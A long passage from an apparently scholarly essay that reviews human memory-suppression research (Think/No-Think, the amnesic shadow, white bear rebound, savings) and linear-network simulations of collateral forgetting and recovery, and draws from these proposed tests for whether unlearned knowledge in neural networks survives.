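Critics answer some of this by arguing that a person who sees *monkey* may silently think of *fruit* and search from there, in which case the new cue is not really new. *Retrieval-induced forgetting in declarative and procedural memory* (2023), a review that favours inhibition, reports conflicting tests of this idea. Camp and colleagues (2005) found forgetting with new cues only when people knew the test was related to what they had studied, which supports the critics. But when Weller and colleagues (2013) told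 people to think back to the original cues, the forgetting disappeared.

Reading may also be a poor comparison, since it could make *orange* more familiar without strengthening its link to *fruit*. Rupprecht and Bäuml (2016) therefore tried a more demanding exercise, in which people saw a word such as *ball* and had to recall its category, *round*. This reduced recall of other words in the category but not recognition of them, whereas ordinary retrieval practice reduced both. Blocking should matter little in a recognition test, because the word is on the screen.

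Rupprecht and Bäuml concluded that inhibition during practice and blocking at the test both contribute to the forgetting. This combined account fits the evidence better than either mechanism alone and explains why controlling the order of recall removes about half of the effect. It is also harder to refute, because a result that contradicts one mechanism can usually be attributed to the other.

Anderson and Spellman (1995) found that forgetting can spread across categories. People studied *blood* and *tomato* under the heading *red*, and *radish* and *cracker* under *food*. Practising *red–blood* made them worse at recalling *radish*, even though they had learned it as a food and were tested on foods. This was apparently because radishes are also red. A list of items studied under the same heading would therefore miss some of those at risk of being forgotten. Murayama and colleagues found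 an average effect of 0.20 across 36 samples of this type.

### The amnesic shadow

Hulbert, Henson and Anderson (2016), in *Inducing amnesia through systemic suppression*, looked for forgetting that does not depend on meaning. The hippocampus becomes less active during suppression, and it is also necessary for forming new memories. If suppression affects the hippocampus as a whole, people should form weaker memories of whatever they experience during suppression, whether or not it resembles what they are suppressing.

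Participants learned word pairs such as *leap–ballet* and then did the Think/No-Think task. Between some trials, they saw a photograph of an object in an unlikely place, such as a peacock in a car park. They imagined how the object had got there and rated how hard this was to explain. Hulbert and colleagues called these pictures *bystanders*. Immediately before and after each picture, participants judged whether numbers were odd or even, so that the surrounding task was always the same. Later they saw the empty car park and tried to recall what had been in it.

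| What participants did before and after the picture | Difference in recall, as a share of the comparison level |
|---|---|
| Suppressed words, compared with recalling words | 42% lower |
| The same, with the test 24 hours later | 45% lower |
| Suppressed words directly, in an experiment on methods | 25% lower |
| Avoided words by thinking of something else | 2% higher, not reliable |
| Did a very hard recall task, compared with an easy one | No difference |

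These figures are relative reductions, not percentage points. If people recalled half of the pictures that fell between two Think trials, a 42% reduction would mean they recalled 29% of those between two No-Think trials. A No-Think trial on only one side of a picture caused less forgetting than No-Think trials on both sides.

The pictures in the comparison condition appeared between trials in which people recalled words. If recalling words had improved memory for those pictures, suppression could have looked harmful without doing any harm. Hulbert and colleagues checked this with a separate group who rehearsed nonsense words and neither recalled nor suppressed anything. Compared with this group, memory was reliably worse for pictures near suppression trials (*p* = 0.027) and somewhat better, though not reliably, for pictures near recall trials. Suppression therefore causes forgetting, but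 the gap of 42 to 45% may include a small benefit from recall.

Several findings count against inattention, the most obvious alternative explanation, in which a person who has just struggled to keep *ballet* out of mind might not look at the next picture properly. Participants spent as long on the pictures in every condition, and they did equally well on the odd-or-even task after suppression and after recall. Suppression also harmed memory for pictures that came before it, when there was nothing yet to distract anyone. The hard recall task required people to retrieve two words, compare them with a third and sometimes update what they had learned. They found it far more difficult than ordinary recall, but their memory for the pictures was no worse.

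The type of memory that people lost also suggests that the hippocampus was involved. In a larger experiment, the bystanders were single words or objects, and participants judged either whether each one was alive or whether it was pleasant. They later recognised the items equally well in all conditions, but they were worse at remembering which judgement they had made about items that had appeared near suppression. In many theories of memory, the hippocampus matters more for such details of context than for a sense of familiarity.

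Finally, Hulbert and colleagues scanned people during the task. Those whose hippocampal activity fell more during suppression also lost more context memory for the bystanders (*r* = 0.55). The average fall across the group narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.078). The analysis covered only 18 people, so the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. This is useful but weak evidence that the mechanism is right.

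### How well the shadow holds up

The 381 participants were spread across seven experiments, and the recall experiments had only about two dozen people in each main group. There were also few pictures. Hulbert and colleagues concentrated on the second half of the session because earlier imaging had found that hippocampal activity drops below its resting level only with practice. In that half, each person saw just four pictures between two acts of suppression. The choice of half affects the result, since the first half showed no reliable shadow.

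Small experiments that find significant effects tend to overestimate them, so the true loss is probably below 42%. Even a 25% loss would be remarkable, since recall of the suppressed words themselves usually falls by a much smaller proportion. The difference may arise because participants drill the word pairs until they know them but see each picture only once, for a few seconds.

*Inducing forgetting of unwanted memories through subliminal reactivation* (Zhu, Anderson and Wang, 2022) tested whether the shadow can also damage memories that people already have. Forty participants learned to associate unpleasant scenes with both objects and words. They later suppressed unrelated, neutral word pairs. Between these trials, pictures of some of the objects flashed for about 17 milliseconds at a time, hidden among patches of visual noise. In a final check, participants could not tell the hidden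 objects they had studied from new ones (50.3% correct, where guessing gives 50%).

They were still less likely to recall a scene if its reminder had appeared between acts of suppression than if the reminder had not appeared. The effect was clear when the cue was the associated word, which had never been on screen during suppression (*d* = 0.51), but it was weaker and narrowly missed significance when the cue was the object itself (*d* = 0.31, *p* = 0.057). Reminders that appeared between acts of recall made no reliable difference. Older memories can therefore be vulnerable even when the person is unaware of them, but only if something reactivates them around the time of suppression.

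The shadow may not be specific to suppression. *Inducing Amnesia via Suppressing Default Network Activity through Focused External Perceptual Attention* (Satish, Hulbert and Anderson, 2025), a conference poster, reports that people also forgot more of what they saw between difficult visual judgements than between easy ones. *Amnesia in healthy people via hippocampal inhibition* (Anderson and Subbulakshmi, 2023) describes similar effects for the *n*-back task, in which people compare each item with one they saw a few steps earlier. Anderson and Subbulakshmi propose that people inhibit memory processes in general whenever they need to turn their attention away from their own thoughts.

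These findings seem to conflict with the 2016 result that a hard task caused no forgetting. The results probably differ because the hard task in 2016 involved retrieving memories, which keeps the hippocampus active, while visual judgements and the *n*-back draw attention away from memory. If so, the shadow can occur without an attempt to forget, but difficulty alone does not cause it.

There is little independent evidence. Anderson is an author of all four of these works, and Hulbert of two. *Shadow-Induced Forgetting in a Game-Based Paradigm on Non-Clinical Adults* (Cho, Suh and colleagues, 2025) shares no authors with the earlier works, but it moved the procedure into a game. Because the task changed along with the laboratory, the study is more relevant to how widely the shadow occurs than to whether the original result replicates. A large, preregistered replication of the peacock experiment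 by an outside laboratory would be more informative, especially after the failures to reproduce suppression-induced forgetting itself.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests whether suppressing a memory harms others related to it in meaning, which is the question that most resembles unlearning. In studies of retrieval-induced forgetting, people recall a competitor but aren't told to suppress anything. In studies of the shadow, people do suppress memories, but Hulbert and colleagues deliberately chose bystanders unrelated to the suppressed words. The two lines of research can't simply be combined to answer the question directly.

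The experiment would not be hard to design. People could learn *waffle–maple* and a separate pair that ends in *oak*, suppress *maple*, and later try to recall *oak*. Researchers would need to compare their recall of *oak* with their recall of an equally memorable word that is unrelated to any suppressed word. *Oak* would also have to stay off the screen during the suppression phase, or any loss might come from the amnesic shadow, which is poorer memory for things seen around the time of suppression.

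It is unclear whether suppressing *maple* would make *oak* harder to recall. If people inhibit the features that make up *maple*, recall of *oak* should get worse, as it did for *radish*, because *oak* shares many of those features. But *oak* might not compete with anything during a No-Think trial, and its association with *maple* might protect it. The method of suppression could matter too. Someone who avoids *maple* by repeatedly thinking of *syrup* is practising the recall of a competitor, so retrieval-induced forgetting would be likely among the other associates of *waffle*. However, that person should show no amnesic shadow, since thought substitution did not impair memory for the bystander pictures.

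### Two predictions for neural networks

If removing a concept from a model works like retrieval-induced forgetting, the damage to other knowledge should depend on how much it overlaps with that concept. Removing knowledge of anthrax, for example, should harm knowledge of other bacteria more than knowledge of French grammar. But the human results give some reason to doubt that the damage would fade smoothly with distance, because people did not forget weak competitors or items with many links to the practised ones. The worst losses may occur in material that shares a good deal with the target but is not closely tied to it.

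If removal resembles the amnesic shadow, the damage should depend little on how close other knowledge is in meaning to the removed concept. A stored model has no counterpart to the seconds around a No-Think trial, so the nearest equivalent would be harm to a process that all its knowledge relies on. Accuracy could then fall as much on French grammar as on bacteriology. Testing a model on topics at several distances from the removed concept would distinguish the two patterns, because damage from overlap should vary with distance, while general damage should lower accuracy by a similar amount everywhere. A model could also show both, with a general decline and extra losses near the removed concept.

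## Experiments on whether suppressed memories and thoughts return

Most of the experiments described so far tested memory soon after suppression, so they don't show whether the suppressed material later returns. The best-known evidence that it returns comes from a different task, in which people try not to think of a white bear. Many clinical psychologists believe that suppression backfires and often cite this task, but the pooled data support that belief only weakly.

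### The white bear experiment

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 students to sit alone and say whatever came to mind into a tape recorder. After a practice run, half the students spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, and rang a bell whenever they thought of or mentioned one. They then spent five minutes trying to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell. The other half did the two tasks in the opposite order.

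| Group | Thoughts of the bear while suppressing | Thoughts of the bear while trying to think of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed first | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Suppressed second | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Both groups thought of a white bear more than once a minute while trying not to, which shows that the task is hard. It does not show that trying made the students think of the bear more, since they thought of it far more often when they meant to. Psychologists call it *immediate enhancement* when people think of a target more often while suppressing it than a comparison group does. Wegner and colleagues did not find this effect.

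The results showed a rebound. Students who had suppressed first later thought of the bear 22 times, compared with 16 times for students who began by thinking about it (*p* < 0.05). They also rang the bell more often as the five minutes went on, whereas ringing slowed down in all the other periods.

The 22 thoughts come from the second half of the session and the 16 from the first half, which weakens the comparison. Tiredness would probably lower the later count and make a rebound harder to detect, but practice at reporting thoughts could raise it. Practice does seem to matter, because in a follow-up that Wegner and colleagues describe, people who had not rehearsed speaking their thoughts aloud reported fewer thoughts of white bears while trying to suppress them.

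### Theories of why the thought returns

According to Wegner's *ironic process theory*, published in 1994, suppression depends on two processes. One is a deliberate, effortful search for something else to think about. The other automatically checks whether the unwanted thought has appeared, and checking for white bears keeps the idea of a white bear easily accessible.

The theory predicts immediate enhancement under *mental load*, for example when a person also has to remember a nine-digit number. Remembering the number uses capacity that the search needs but barely affects the monitor. The theory can also explain rebound, because a person who stops suppressing ends the search while the thought is still easy to reach.

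Wegner and colleagues had earlier proposed that the things people use to distract themselves from a thought later remind them of it. A student who looks at a computer to avoid thinking of the bear may come to associate the two, so that the computer later brings the bear to mind. Consistent with this, students in their second experiment who had one specific thought to turn to during suppression were less preoccupied with the bear afterwards, perhaps because they had formed one such association instead of many.

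Another explanation is *reactance*, the urge to do something because it is forbidden. Wegner and colleagues doubted this because an order to think of a bear also restricts freedom. If reactance were the cause, students given that order should have been especially keen to avoid the bear when the second task allowed it, but they were not.

Wallaert, Ward and Mann (2023) revived the idea in *Taming the white bear*. In a pilot study, people forbidden to eat some candy felt their freedom was restricted, while people told to eat it felt no more restricted than a control group. Prohibitions may therefore provoke more resistance than commands. In the main experiment, 108 students tried not to think of a white bear for five minutes while remembering a number. Half were also told that they should feel free to think of it if they needed to.

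| Instruction | Thoughts of the bear, one-digit number | Thoughts of the bear, nine-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Try not to think of it | 3.2 | 6.0 |
| Try not to, but feel free if you need to | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Permission to fail removed almost all of the harm done by the longer number. Reactance predicts this, but the permission may also have changed how hard people tried. In a separate check with 339 people, those who had permission reported less effort (4.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.2). Under ironic process theory, someone who tries less may also monitor less, so the experiment does not fully distinguish between the two explanations. Wallaert and colleagues measured thoughts only during suppression, so their result may not apply to rebound.

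Another theory, from Förster and Liberman, is that people notice that the bear keeps coming to mind, infer that they must want to think about it, and do so once the ban ends. Niczyporuk notes that this explains some findings that ironic process theory has trouble with. One way to test the theory is to tell people beforehand that everyone finds the task difficult. They would then have less reason to infer that they want to think about the bear, so the rebound should shrink.

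If people think of the bear because they resent being told not to, or because they have misjudged their own wishes, the rebound is not evidence that suppression strengthened a stored memory.

### What the pooled studies show

*Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2020) combined 83 effects from 31 studies. In the comparison condition, people were asked to concentrate on the target thought. A positive *d* means the target came to mind more often, or was more accessible, among people who suppressed it.

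| When researchers measured thoughts | Comparisons | Average *d* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no mental load | 35 | −1.38 | −1.84 to −0.93 |
| During suppression, with mental load | 7 | 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.61 |
| Afterwards | 41 | 0.19 | 0.02 to 0.35 |

During suppression, people had more target thoughts than the comparison group only when under cognitive load, which fits ironic process theory. A small rebound followed suppression. Load during suppression had no detectable effect on the rebound, but only three comparisons tested this.

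After a correction for *small-study bias*, the tendency of small published studies to exaggerate an effect, the estimated rebound was −0.07, which is not distinguishable from zero. The correction uses the relation between studies' precision and their results to estimate the effect without this bias. An alternative version gave −0.18, a small effect in the opposite direction. The effects during suppression remained significant after the main correction, though the one without load shrank from −1.38 to −0.53.

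The correction may have mattered so much because the four largest samples with a measure of rebound, which had between 87 and 144 people each, all showed a slightly negative effect. Still, Wang and colleagues do not conclude that rebound is absent, noting that such corrections are unreliable when results vary as widely as these do.

The choice of comparison group limits what all of these findings show. A *d* of −1.38 means only that people think of a bear less when avoiding the thought than when concentrating on it. They may still think of it far more than people given no instructions about bears, so the large effect doesn't show that suppression works well.

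Load can also disrupt concentration, so some of the gap of 0.34 may have arisen because the comparison group failed to keep the thought in mind, not because suppression brought it to mind. Wang and colleagues count both as part of the ironic effect, since in both cases people do the opposite of what they intend. But someone deciding whether to suppress a thought would want to know how suppression compares with leaving the thought alone.

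Rebound is hard to measure because the comparison group, which concentrates on a bear for the first five minutes, may tire of it. If so, that group would think of the bear less in the next period, and the people who had suppressed it would seem to rebound even if suppression had no effect. A third group that thinks freely during the first period would help distinguish a real rebound from this effect. Some experiments have included such a group, but Wang and colleagues left those comparisons out because people thinking freely have no goal they could fail to meet.

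The effect of load is also hard to separate from the method of measurement. All five positive results under load came from indirect measures, such as reaction times, while the two results based on self-reports were negative. One comparison without load used a covert measure and also found more target thoughts among suppressors (*d* = 0.99). Indirect measures may therefore account for some of the difference between the load and no-load averages.

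However, cognitive load probably has an effect of its own. Wegner and Erber (1992) found that load reversed the difference between suppressing and concentrating within a single study, and Wallaert and colleagues found that people reported nearly twice as many thoughts of white bears when they had a longer number to remember.

### The case for rebound

An average near zero could hide a real effect that occurs only in some conditions. An earlier meta-analysis, *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* (Abramowitz, Tolin and Street, 2001), which has the same title as the white bear paper, found a small to moderate rebound that varied with the suppressed thought and how researchers measured the rebound.

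The later data contain a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues list four comparisons that measured rebound covertly or indirectly, and all four effects were large, from 0.60 to 0.94. This would make sense if people under-report thoughts they believe they should not have. Three of the four large samples with negative results also compared people with their own earlier baseline, so boredom could have lowered the later count.

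Another argument is that laboratory sessions are too short and their targets too trivial. Trinder and Salkovskis (1994) had people suppress their own intrusive thoughts for four days outside the laboratory, and found a large increase in those thoughts relative to the comparison group (*d* = 1.67). Wang and colleagues also left out eight eligible studies because they could not calculate an effect size. One of these, by Wegner, Wenzlaff and Kozak (2004), reported that suppressed thoughts returned in dreams.

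These are good reasons to keep looking for rebound, but they do not establish it. The four covert or indirect measures came from samples of 29 to 66 people, and small-study bias would be worst in samples that small. Niczyporuk also notes that indirect measures do not consistently agree with people's own reports. The four-day study had 32 participants and measured intrusions during suppression, not after it. A convincing test would be large and preregistered, use both indirect measures and self-reports, and include a group allowed to think freely.

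### Why the two tasks disagree

In a December 2025 review, Niczyporuk concludes that suppression-induced forgetting is much better supported than rebound. Depending on the meta-analysis, between 18% and 46% of the rebound effects were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Failures to find forgetting in the Think/No-Think task are less common, and there are fewer signs of publication bias.

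The comparison is fair, even allowing for the null result Wiechert and colleagues obtained online. Nardo and Anderson confirm that the same procedure produced robust forgetting in the laboratory. The replication across many laboratories, with about 4,000 people in 21 countries, should give a better estimate of how reliable the effect is.

If both effects are real, differences between the tasks might explain why one produces forgetting and the other a rebound:

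- *Length.* People avoid one white bear for several minutes, but they suppress about a dozen Think/No-Think items for a few seconds at a time.
- *Willingness.* After the white bear task, people can choose how much to think about the bear. A memory test leaves less room for this, particularly when experimenters pay for correct answers.
- *Naming the target.* The white bear instructions mention the bear, so people have to remember what they are supposed to avoid. In the other task they see only the cue.

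Anderson and Huddleston think the most serious problem with the white bear task is that the instructions name the target. Niczyporuk is less convinced, because people think of the bear less while suppressing it, and because people can also name their everyday intrusive thoughts. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, raise other objections to the instructions. "Try not to think" does not specify a method, so some people may block the thought while others daydream. Asking people to ring a bell "every time" the bear comes to mind also implies that it will. These criticisms are plausible, but Mamat also co-authored the main study on suppression as a mental health treatment, discussed below, and so is not a neutral judge.

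Forgetting and rebound are also compatible in principle. The Think/No-Think test measures whether a cue can bring back a particular word learned an hour earlier, while the white bear task measures how often people think of a familiar idea that they are in no danger of forgetting. Suppression could therefore make a word harder to retrieve and still make people more preoccupied with the topic.

The two tasks can be compared more directly during suppression. In some Think/No-Think experiments, people report after each trial whether the unwanted memory came to mind. According to Nardo and Anderson, these intrusions reliably become less frequent with repetition. This is strong evidence against the idea that each attempt to suppress a memory makes the next attempt harder, at least for healthy people and short trials.

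### How long the forgetting lasts

Forgetting caused by suppression can fade without a rebound. Noreen and MacLeod (2014), in *To think or not to think, that is the question*, asked 24 people who had never been depressed to produce 24 memories from their own lives, half of them pleasant and half unpleasant. The participants then suppressed some memories and recalled others. In an immediate test, they forgot both pleasant and unpleasant memories that they had suppressed, but this effect was gone when they returned 12 to 13 months later. In a second study, with 27 people, the effect was also gone after three to four months.

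The effect may have disappeared because the suppressed memories recovered, or because people forgot the baseline memories until they were equally hard to recall. Nardo and Anderson add that the benefit of practising recall had also disappeared at these follow-ups. A single session of suppression or recall practice may be too little to affect memories from a person's own life for months.

Noreen and MacLeod also report something closer to rebound. People who were initially worse at forgetting the suppressed memories were more likely, after the delay, to recall them better than baseline memories, which they had neither suppressed nor practised. This is the right comparison for detecting rebound, but the result may have a simpler explanation. Some people's suppressed memories may have happened to be more memorable than their baseline memories from the start. Those people would look like poor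 suppressors at the first test and seem to show rebound at the second, even if suppression had no effect on them.

Longer training also showed no sign of rebound, though the study measured a different outcome. Mamat and Anderson (2023) had people spend three days suppressing thoughts about events that might happen to them. Niczyporuk reports that participants remembered the suppressed events less well straight after training, and that the researchers found no paradoxical effects. Three months later, people who had suppressed feared events showed further improvement in symptoms of depression. However, Mamat and colleagues note that over 80% of participants reported long-term use of the technique outside the laboratory, so any lasting benefit may come from continued suppression rather than the original three days.

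The age of a memory when suppression begins may also matter. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Memory consolidation reconfigures neural pathways involved in the suppression of emotional memories*, trained men to associate faces with unpleasant pictures. The men learned half of the pairs a day before the suppression phase and the other half 30 minutes before it. They studied both sets until they could recall every picture, and each set had its own baseline items.

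Suppression caused less forgetting of the day-old pictures than of the new ones (*p* = 0.027 for the difference, in 18 men). It lowered activity in the hippocampus for the new pictures but not for the day-old ones. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern of forgetting in another 25 people, and again with neutral pictures in a further group. They attribute the difference to *consolidation*, in which a memory becomes more stable and depends less on the hippocampus. The participants had slept between the two sessions, but the design cannot separate the effect of sleep from that of time.

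This seems to conflict with the meta-analysis by Clark and colleagues, in which suppression caused more forgetting of autobiographical memories than of words or pictures. Autobiographical memories are usually much more than a day old. This may be because experimenters pair each old memory with a new cue just before the suppression phase, so people could lose the new association while the old memory remains intact. Tests of autobiographical memory also often score details, which may be easier to lose than the memory as a whole.

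Retrieval-induced forgetting likewise tends to disappear when people practice retrieval long after studying. Evidence is mixed on how long the forgetting lasts once it occurs.

The amnesic shadow had not faded after a day in the one experiment that tested it. This may be because people never formed strong memories of the bystander pictures. Time or a better cue can restore access only to details that a person stored.

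### Signs that a memory survives

Research on fear has the clearest terms for how a response that seems to have gone can come back. In a typical experiment, people see a coloured shape followed by a mild electric shock until the shape alone makes them sweat slightly. They then see the shape many times without a shock, and the reaction fades (*extinction*). It can return merely because time has passed (*spontaneous recovery*), because people see the shape somewhere other than where extinction took place (*renewal*), or because they receive a few shocks without the shape (*reinstatement*). Researchers usually interpret this to mean that extinction leaves much of the original learning in place and adds new learning that competes with it. Extinction differs from suppression because people look at the shape repeatedly and do not try to forget.

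Relearning can reveal a surviving memory even when people can recall nothing. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus observed that he could relearn forgotten lists faster than he had first learned them. The time or effort saved is called *savings*. For example, someone who needed ten attempts to learn a list and four to relearn it has savings of 60%. Some of the savings may come from practice at learning lists, so a careful experimenter also measures how quickly the person learns a new list of equal difficulty. If the person relearns the old list faster than the new one, some trace of it has probably survived. The suppression experiments described above did not measure relearning, so they could have missed surviving traces of the words that people failed to recall.

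### Which findings can guide questions about models

The return of extinguished fear and the savings in relearning are the best supported of these findings, and they suggest three ways to test an unlearned neural network. Renewal suggests testing the model with prompts unlike those used in unlearning. Reinstatement suggests training it on a little related material that does not contain the answers, then checking whether the answers return. Savings suggests retraining it on the removed material and comparing its progress with that of a model that never learned it. These tests can be used without assuming that a network forgets the way a person does.

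The evidence for suppression-induced forgetting in people is strong enough to justify asking whether a model still stores material it no longer produces. But the average human loss of about six percentage points can't be used to predict how much a model will lose, because changing a model's weights can be far more destructive than a person trying to suppress a memory. Human forgetting also fades over several months, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect the same of a model whose weights stay fixed.

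The effect of mental load is less certain because it rests on seven comparisons, but it is still worth testing. It involves telling people to avoid a thought, so the closest equivalent for a language model is a prompt telling it not to mention something while it works on another task, as some white bear tests on these models do.

Rebound after suppression is too poorly established to use for predicting what a model will do. If an unlearned model did better than the original after the same further training, that would be evidence of rebound in that model, and the white bear experiments would add little to that evidence.

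## Theory and simulations of shared storage

A neural network usually stores many memories in the same weights, an arrangement called a *distributed representation*. This shared storage is enough to produce both collateral forgetting and recovery, even in a network with only two weights.

### A network with two items

The network has two inputs and one output. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

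$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Let item *a* be a fact about anthrax, with inputs (1, 0), and item *b* a fact about a related bacterium, with inputs (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, 0.5) produce the correct output, 1, for both.

The *overlap* between the items, *c*, is the sum of the products of their matching inputs. Here it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Both items have length 1, so *c* would be 1 if they were identical and 0 if they had nothing in common.

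Suppose an engineer wants the output for *a* to be 0. Many pairs of weights would achieve this, but *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) proved that training a linear network in small steps leads to the pair closest to the starting weights. That pair comes from subtracting *a* from the starting weights. The engineer then notices the damage to *b* and retrains the network on *b* alone.

| Step | Weights | Output for *a* | Output for *b* |
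|---|---|---|---|
| The network has learned both items | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| The engineer removes *a* | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.4 |
| The engineer retrains *b* | (0.36, 0.98) | 0.36 | 1 |

Removing *a* lowers the output for *b* by *c*, to 1 − *c* = 0.4. To repair *b*, training adds *c* times *b* to the weights. Because *b* overlaps with *a*, this also raises the output for *a* by *c* × *c*, or 0.36, although the engineer never showed *a* to the network again. The drop in *b* is collateral forgetting, and the partial return of *a* is recovery. Both happen because the two items share weights.

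Recovery depends on the square of the overlap, so it is always smaller than the damage. An item with an overlap of 0.1 loses a tenth of its output when the engineer removes *a*, and retraining it restores only a hundredth of *a*. But if ten items each have an overlap of 0.3 with *a* and none with one another, retraining all ten brings *a* back to 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. Retraining many loosely related facts could therefore restore most of a removed one.

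### Removing one item without damaging the other

The engineer can avoid both effects by changing the weights in a different direction. Subtracting *cb* from *a* leaves only the part of *a* that does not overlap with *b*. The engineer scales this part so that it still takes the output for *a* to 0, and subtracts it from the weights:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{a - cb}{1 - c^2}$$

This gives weights of (0, 1.25). The output for *a* is 0 and the output for *b* is still 1, so retraining *b* changes nothing and *a* stays at 0. However, the change to the weights is larger, with a length of 1.25 instead of 1. This length is 1/√(1 − *c*²), so it grows quickly as the items become more alike, reaching 2.3 for an overlap of 0.9 and 7.1 for an overlap of 0.99. If the items are identical, no change to the weights can give them different outputs.

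A retain set serves a similar purpose in unlearning, but it doesn't protect items left out of it. For example, a third item with inputs (0, 1) has no overlap with *a* but an overlap of 0.8 with *b*. The simple removal leaves its output at 0.5, whereas the careful removal raises it to 1.25, so protecting *b* shifts the damage to one of *b*'s neighbours.

Another option is to reduce the overlap before any forgetting occurs. French (1991) argued in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* that overlap directly causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new learning destroys what a network already knew, and that reducing the overlap lessens the problem. Less overlap would help with unlearning too, but it has to be created during training, and engineers usually receive removal requests afterward.

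### Why this mechanism cannot cause rebound

Retraining on other items cannot raise the output for *a* above its original value of 1, no matter how many items the engineer uses. It can restore only the part of *a* that those items jointly cover, which is at most all of it. The matched comparison is the original network after the same retraining. That network's output for *b* is already correct, so retraining leaves the network unchanged and *a* stays at 1. The unlearned network reaches 0.36 in the example and could at best equal the original. If an unlearned model ever exceeded its original, a different mechanism would have to be responsible.

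That conclusion holds only for linear networks. A language model has many layers, and training changes how the inner layers represent each item, so the overlap can change during unlearning or retraining. The outputs also compete, because making one word more probable makes others less so. Training in the example stops when the output reaches 0, whereas some unlearning methods have no such stopping point. The example also includes nothing that corresponds to a person's effort to keep a thought out of mind. Multi-layer networks therefore need separate simulations.

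### Early simulations of relearning

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, trained a network with one layer of *hidden units*, which lie between the inputs and the outputs. It learned 100 random associations between ten-digit binary strings in 1,300 passes through the set. They then damaged this knowledge by teaching the network five new associations without rehearsing the old ones. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the original 100.

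When Hinton and Plaut retrained the network on 50 of the 100 associations, the other 50 improved too, and in the early stages they improved almost as much as the retrained ones. The result held even when they retrained only ten and left out 90. The associations were random, so the network could not work out the missing ones from the rest. They improved because retraining pushed all the weights back towards their old values.

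They also analysed a simpler network with no hidden units. When inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, two random items scaled to length 1 have an overlap *c* of about 0.5. Retraining one item is then expected to improve an untrained item by *c*², or 25%, of what it would gain from being retrained itself. These gains add up across retrained items, so with 50 of them the expected improvement rises to 94% of that for the retrained items. The advantage shrinks as retraining continues.

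The size of the effect depends heavily on how items overlap. If inputs average zero, random items in a large network hardly overlap, and transfer between items almost disappears. Hinton and Plaut point out that larger networks can also hold more items, so retraining a fixed fraction of the items may still have a substantial effect.

Unusually, each connection in their network had both a slow weight for lasting knowledge and a fast weight that decayed towards zero. Relearning in the fast weights could temporarily cancel the damage to the old associations, and the newer associations returned as the fast weights decayed. Recovery does not depend on having two kinds of weight, since the same analysis applies to ordinary weights.

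Performance on untrained items could also rise through *generalisation*, in which practice on some items teaches a rule that helps with others. Generalisation would help even if the network had never learned the untrained items, whereas recovery depends on that earlier learning. Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, separated the two and found recovery without generalisation in networks with hidden units. Conditions that produced more recovery also moved the weights further back towards their values after the original learning, which is direct evidence for the proposed cause. To make the same distinction when testing whether unlearned material has returned, researchers give a never-trained model the same further training.

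### Free-lunch learning

Stone and Jupp named the effect "free-lunch learning" because relearning some forgotten items improves memory of others without retraining them. They studied linear networks that forget when random noise is added to their weights, a simple model of memories that drift over time.

The two-item network shows what happens. Noise produces an error in the output for each item, and because the items overlap, their errors tend to go in the same direction. Let *σ*² be the expected squared error for each item. Relearning *b* removes all of its error, and changes the error for *a* by *c* times as much. The expected squared error for *a* falls to

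$$\sigma^2(1 - 2c^2 + c^2) = \sigma^2(1 - c^2)$$

With an overlap of 0.6, the reduction is 36%. This holds only on average, because noise sometimes pushes the two errors in opposite directions, and relearning *b* then makes *a* worse. At this overlap, relearning *b* has about a 61% chance of improving *a*. Stone and Jupp put the chance at 68%, averaged over random pairs of items in a two-weight network.

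If the number of items grows in proportion to the number of weights, the probability that relearning some items improves performance on the rest approaches 1 as the network gets larger. Under the simplest assumptions, the expected share of the error removed equals the number of relearned items divided by the number of weights. Relearning 90 of 100 items would then remove 90% of the error on the remaining ten in a network of 100 weights, but only 9% in a network of 1,000 weights.

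This formula assumes that items point in random directions. Under that assumption, retraining a model with billions of weights on a few thousand sentences should restore almost nothing. Facts about related topics probably overlap far more than random vectors do, so a large recovery in a language model would depend on how the model organises its knowledge as well as on its having many shared weights.

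In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) found that the result also depends on how the network forgot. They replaced random drift with decay, in which every weight shrinks towards zero by the same proportion. Relearning some items then made performance on the others worse on average.

This is surprising, since the items and the overlaps are the same as before. Suppose all the weights in the two-item network halve, so that both outputs fall from 1 to 0.5. Relearning *b* then raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.8, which is closer to the correct output of 1, and the squared error for *a* falls from 0.25 to 0.04. But if the correct output for *a* had been −1, decay would have left it at −0.5, and relearning *b* would have moved it further from the correct output, to −0.2, raising the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64. If the two cases are equally likely, the average squared error rises from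 0.25 to 0.34.

| How the network lost *a* | Change in squared error for *a* after relearning *b* (overlap 0.6) |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the weights | Falls by 36% on average |
| All weights shrink towards zero | Rises by 36% on average |
| An engineer removes *a* by the smallest change | Falls by 59% |

Deliberate removal produces the most recovery because the damage to *b* comes entirely from the removal of *a*, so repairing *b* always undoes part of that removal, whatever the sign of the correct output. Unlearning may therefore be more prone to this kind of recovery than ordinary forgetting.

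### Do people show the same recovery?

In 2001, Stone, Hunkin and Hornby had people learn the positions of letters on a scrambled computer keyboard and then gave them time to forget. Stone (2007) recounts in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* that relearning some of the positions also improved memory for the others. In a control condition, participants learned new material instead of relearning the old, and Stone and Jupp proved that a linear network should recover less in that case.

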